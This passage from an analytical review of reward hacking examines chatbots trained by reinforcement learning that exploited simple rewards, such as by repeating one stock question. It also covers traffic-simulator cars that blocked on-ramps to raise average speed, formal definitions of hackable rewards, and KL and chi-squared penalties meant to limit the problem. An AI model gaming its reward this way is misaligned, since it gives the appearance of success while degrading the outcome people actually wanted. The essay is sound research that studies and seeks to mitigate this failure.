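In other words, the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans a three-room house, where each clean room is worth one point to the owner. If the proxy gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the two rewards never rank two cleaning plans in opposite orders. They can do so if the proxy counts only the attic, because it then scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers two clean rooms to one.

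Case 4 contains such a pair. The REINFORCE question bot earned more question reward than the VHRL question bot, but people rated the VHRL bot much higher. The ratings come from the same study, so they are directly comparable.

However, almost every proxy is hackable. This example with invented scores shows why.

| Bot | Question score | Quality of conversation |
|---|---|---|
| A: asks varied, sensible questions | 1 | 3 |
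| B: makes sensible remarks | 0 | 2 |
| C: writes gibberish | 0 | 0 |
| Mixture: behaves like A in 20% of conversations and like C in the rest | 0.2 | 0.6 |

If A, B and C are the only bots available, the question score never ranks a worse bot above a better one, though it fails to distinguish B from C. Adding the mixture changes this, because the mixture has a higher question score than B but is much worse to talk to.

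Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If the available policies include some policy together with all slight changes to its probabilities, two rewards are hackable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This holds even among policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy. Training a chatbot makes slight changes to its probabilities, so the theorem is relevant, although a real network cannot make every possible change.

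By this definition, practically any hand-written conversational reward is hackable, so the definition cannot distinguish the question score from a better one. Skalse and colleagues consider it arguably too strict, and they point out that a hackable reward will not necessarily be hacked. To show that hacking occurred, one has to look at what the bot learned to do in training.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, base their definition on that comparison. A reward is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward in the situations and actions that occur under a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of behaving. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition, calls it less strict than that of Skalse and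 colleagues, and uses it to prove that its corrected reward functions are not hackable.

The definition suits the chatbot studies because the chatbot before reinforcement learning is a natural base policy. But it assumes that the optimisation worked, so a fair test must also require a high score, as the opening section does. The bot trained with discrete batch-constrained Q-learning would probably fail that condition. In 2020, users reacted less positively to it than to the chatbot it started from (−0.20 against −0.04), and those reactions were part of its reward.

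Human ratings have to stand in for the true reward here, but they are only a proxy for good conversation. People rated the REINFORCE question bot lowest, yet chatted with it the longest.

### Which cases pass the test

The question bot in Case 4 passes because its question score rose above the starting chatbot's during training, as Saleh and colleagues' plot shows, while its ratings were lower. The requirement that the proxy correlate with quality is harder to check. See and colleagues' results make a weak positive correlation plausible, but the MIT team did not list the question score among the scores that matched users' votes.

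Batch Q meets the test for exploitation only on its question score. In 2019 Jaques and colleagues compared standardised scores for each part of the reward across their bots. They concluded that the bots without KL-control exploited simple rewards such as asking questions "at the expense of realistic language". As in Case 3, the judgement covers only this part of the reward, but the question rewards are clear cases of exploitation.

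The bot rewarded for its own positive words also meets the definitions if the true reward is how much people like the conversation. But both definitions take the true reward as given, and the designers also wanted the positive tone discussed in Case 5. They never stated how much tone mattered compared with variety and relevance, so it is more accurate to say that this bot overdid something they partly wanted.

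The repetition score in Case 2 is hackable in principle, because the looping conversation can score higher than one between two speakers who stay on one subject. But without scores from before and after training, or separate ratings of the looping conversations, the transcript from Li and colleagues shows only that the score can miss such loops.

The ease-of-answering bot does not meet the test, because people preferred its conversations to its predecessor's. The case also remains weakly documented, because the ease-of-answering score was not tested on its own.

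The two question bots in Case 4 also support the warning that a hackable reward is not always hacked. The same reward formula produced both the highest-rated and the lowest-rated of the ten bots in that study. Skalse and colleagues describe a common pattern in which the proxy and true rewards first rise together, and then the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps rising. The VHRL bot earned less question reward than the REINFORCE bot, so it may have stopped earlier on such a curve. But the two bots also learned by different methods, so this is only one possible explanation.

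### Comparison with a traffic simulator

Four features of these cases could seem peculiar to language. A question mark is trivial to produce. The same sentence can be a reply to almost any message. The quality of a reply depends on what came before, which a score for a single turn doesn't measure. Designers already have a model of ordinary language that they can use as a constraint. A case of reward hacking outside language can help test whether these features are in fact peculiar to it.

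Laidlaw and colleagues used a simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among many human drivers and help regulate traffic. The aim was to keep everyone's total commuting time low, and the proxy was the average speed of all vehicles. When the cars drove roughly as people do, higher speeds went with shorter commutes. After training on speed alone, the cars blocked the highway on-ramps. Traffic already on the highway then moved freely, which raised the average speed, while the cars on the ramps could not move.

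| Training in the traffic simulator | True reward (minus the commuting time, in thousands) |
|---|---|
| None (a model of human driving) | −2.28 |
| Speed reward alone | −57.38 |
| Speed reward with a KL penalty on each action | −1.33 |
| Speed reward with Laidlaw and colleagues' own penalty | −1.15 |
| True reward (impossible in practice) | −0.93 |

Rewarded signs can be easy to produce outside language too. Parking on a ramp is one example. In another of Laidlaw and colleagues' environments, a robot that waters tomatoes can earn extra proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered, much like adding a question mark to a sentence that asks nothing sensible.

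Using one reply in every situation is closer to being special to language. A chatbot can type "What music do you like?" after any message, but a car can block a ramp only if it is on one. The question score also depended only on the reply, so the reply that scored best after one message scored best after all of them. Average speed depends on where all the cars are, and no single manoeuvre maximises it everywhere.

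The designers could have made the score depend on the user's message, but the fixed replies in Deriu and colleagues' experiment suggest this might not have been enough.

Other tasks also depend on history. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a program to give insulin to simulated diabetes patients, using a proxy reward that put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy looked normal at each step, but over time it took patients' glucose levels far outside the healthy range. A KL penalty on each action did not help, as the true reward was −73.4 (again in thousands), compared with −72.6 for the base policy.

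The remedy that worked was a KL penalty on changes in the occupancy measure, which describes how often a policy reaches each situation and what it does there. This improved the result to −48.9. A chatbot could drift in the same way, with every sentence close to ordinary language while the conversation as a whole becomes monotonous. This would fit the KL-control bots in the MIT studies, which wrote plausible sentences but were much less varied than the original chatbots. The small size of the log could also explain their reduced variety, and nobody has tested one explanation against the other.

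Laidlaw and colleagues note that the two kinds of penalty are equivalent when a language model is rewarded for one isolated reply. They expect the penalties to differ once language models are trained over conversations of many turns, as the small chatbots already were.

The traffic experiment also had a model of ordinary behaviour, a standard model of human driving. Penalising departures from it worked better than KL-control did for the chatbots. The trained cars had shorter commutes than the human-like drivers, whereas none of the KL-control bots in the MIT studies got a higher total rating than the chatbot it started from. The main advantage of language is convenience, since the chatbot before reinforcement learning already serves as the model.

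The exploits also differ in how unusual they are. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the cars' behaviour stands out from normal driving. The exploit in Case 4 was probably an ordinary sentence, since people do ask each other what music they like, and only its frequency was strange. This may be the most distinctive feature of the chatbot cases, and it makes a constraint based on ordinary language less effective.

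### Why one repeated question is worse than twenty

A theorem by Laidlaw and colleagues helps to explain why this frequency matters. It gives a minimum for the change in true reward:

change in true reward ≥ (1/ρ) × [change in proxy reward − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)]

Both changes are relative to the base policy, in standard deviations under that policy, and ρ is the correlation between the two rewards. The symbol χ² (chi-squared) measures the distance between the new policy and the base policy:

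χ² = Σ (new probability² / base probability) − 1

Suppose the base chatbot asks a question in 20% of its replies, choosing equally among 20 questions, so each question appears in 1% of replies. Training raises the share of replies that ask a question to 60%, either by tripling the probability of every question or by making the bot ask the same question in 60% of its replies. The question score rises by exactly one standard deviation in both cases. This table assumes a correlation of 0.5 and treats each reply as a separate decision.

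| How the bot reaches 60% questions | χ² | KL divergence | Guaranteed change in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 questions at 3% each | 1.0 | 0.38 | At least +0.27 |
| One question at 60% | 35.2 | 2.18 | None (the minimum is −8.3) |

The varied bot is certain to improve. The theorem allows almost any outcome for the repetitive bot, so a disaster is possible but not predicted. This matches the contrast between the two question bots in Case 4.

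The example also shows why Laidlaw and colleagues prefer a χ² penalty to the usual KL penalty. Moving from varied questions to one repeated question multiplies the KL divergence by about 6 and χ² by about 35, so a χ² penalty would discourage a stock phrase more strongly. In their test on a language model, the difference between the penalties was small. With a larger reward model standing in for the true reward, the model scored 16.37 before training, 9.16 after training without a penalty, 16.81 with the KL penalty and 16.94 with the χ² penalty.

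### How much of the evidence survives the objections

**The chatbots already looped and repeated themselves without the rewards.** See and colleagues' plain chatbot also asked many questions without being rewarded for them. This objection rules out Case 2 as evidence of gaming, and it means that a single transcript proves little in any of the cases.

People rated both Batch Q and the REINFORCE question bot as far less varied than the chatbots they started from.

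**Offline learning can produce similar failures.** This objection applies to the broken grammar and long replies in Case 3. It also applies to Case 5, more strongly than the ratings of the bot rewarded for its own positive words would suggest on their own. In 2020 Jaques and colleagues trained eight bots by the same offline method, each on a different reward, and all eight had lower total ratings than the original chatbot. The other seven can therefore serve as a control for the bot rewarded for positive words.

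| | Original chatbot | Average of the other seven bots | Bot rewarded for its own positive words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total rating | 16.03 | 14.31 | 12.05 |
| Diversity | 4.05 | 2.82 | 1.88 |

The cheerful bot lost 2.17 points of diversity, while the other seven bots lost an average of 1.23. The training method or the small log may therefore account for more than half of the cheerful bot's loss, and its particular reward for only the remaining 0.94 points. This comparison is imperfect because each of the other rewards could also have encouraged some repetition. Case 4 is unaffected because its bots learned in self-play.

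**The samples were small.** Each bot had 40 ratings in the 2020 study and 45 in the older set, all from workers in the United States. With so few ratings, most rankings of the single-reward bots are unreliable. The best and worst of the eight in 2020 were 3.43 points apart. The margin of error would be about 2.7 points for two bots chosen in advance, but these two were the most extreme of 28 possible pairs, and a standard correction for that widens the margin to about 4.4. The data therefore do not establish that even these two bots differed.

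The gap of 7.33 points between Batch Q and its starting chatbot is much more reliable, with a margin of about 2.2. Saleh and colleagues printed no margins for Case 4. In the MIT studies, the margin for a bot's diversity rating was usually about half a point. If the margins in Case 4 were similar, the REINFORCE question bot was clearly less varied than all nine others, since the next lowest rating was 1.22 points higher.

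**Three of the four main papers come from one group.** Natasha Jaques, Asma Ghandeharioun, Judy Hanwen Shen and Rosalind Picard co-wrote all three papers on the question and sentiment rewards. The studies also share a chat website, a type of chatbot, training conversations from the same Reddit forum and much of the reward design. A fault in any of these could have affected all three. The 2020 paper reprints ratings from 2019, so agreement between those figures is not a replication. The finding was also useful to the group, because the exploited question score helped to motivate the methods they were proposing.

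Because of this objection, the cases can't be counted as several independent teams finding the same failure. Other studies still support the general pattern, although they used different rewards. Su and colleagues' bots asked about people's favourite food regardless of context, and Zhao and colleagues' much larger models learned to ask unnecessary questions. No outside group is known to have repeated the MIT experiment with the question reward, even though the chatbots' code is public and the models are small.
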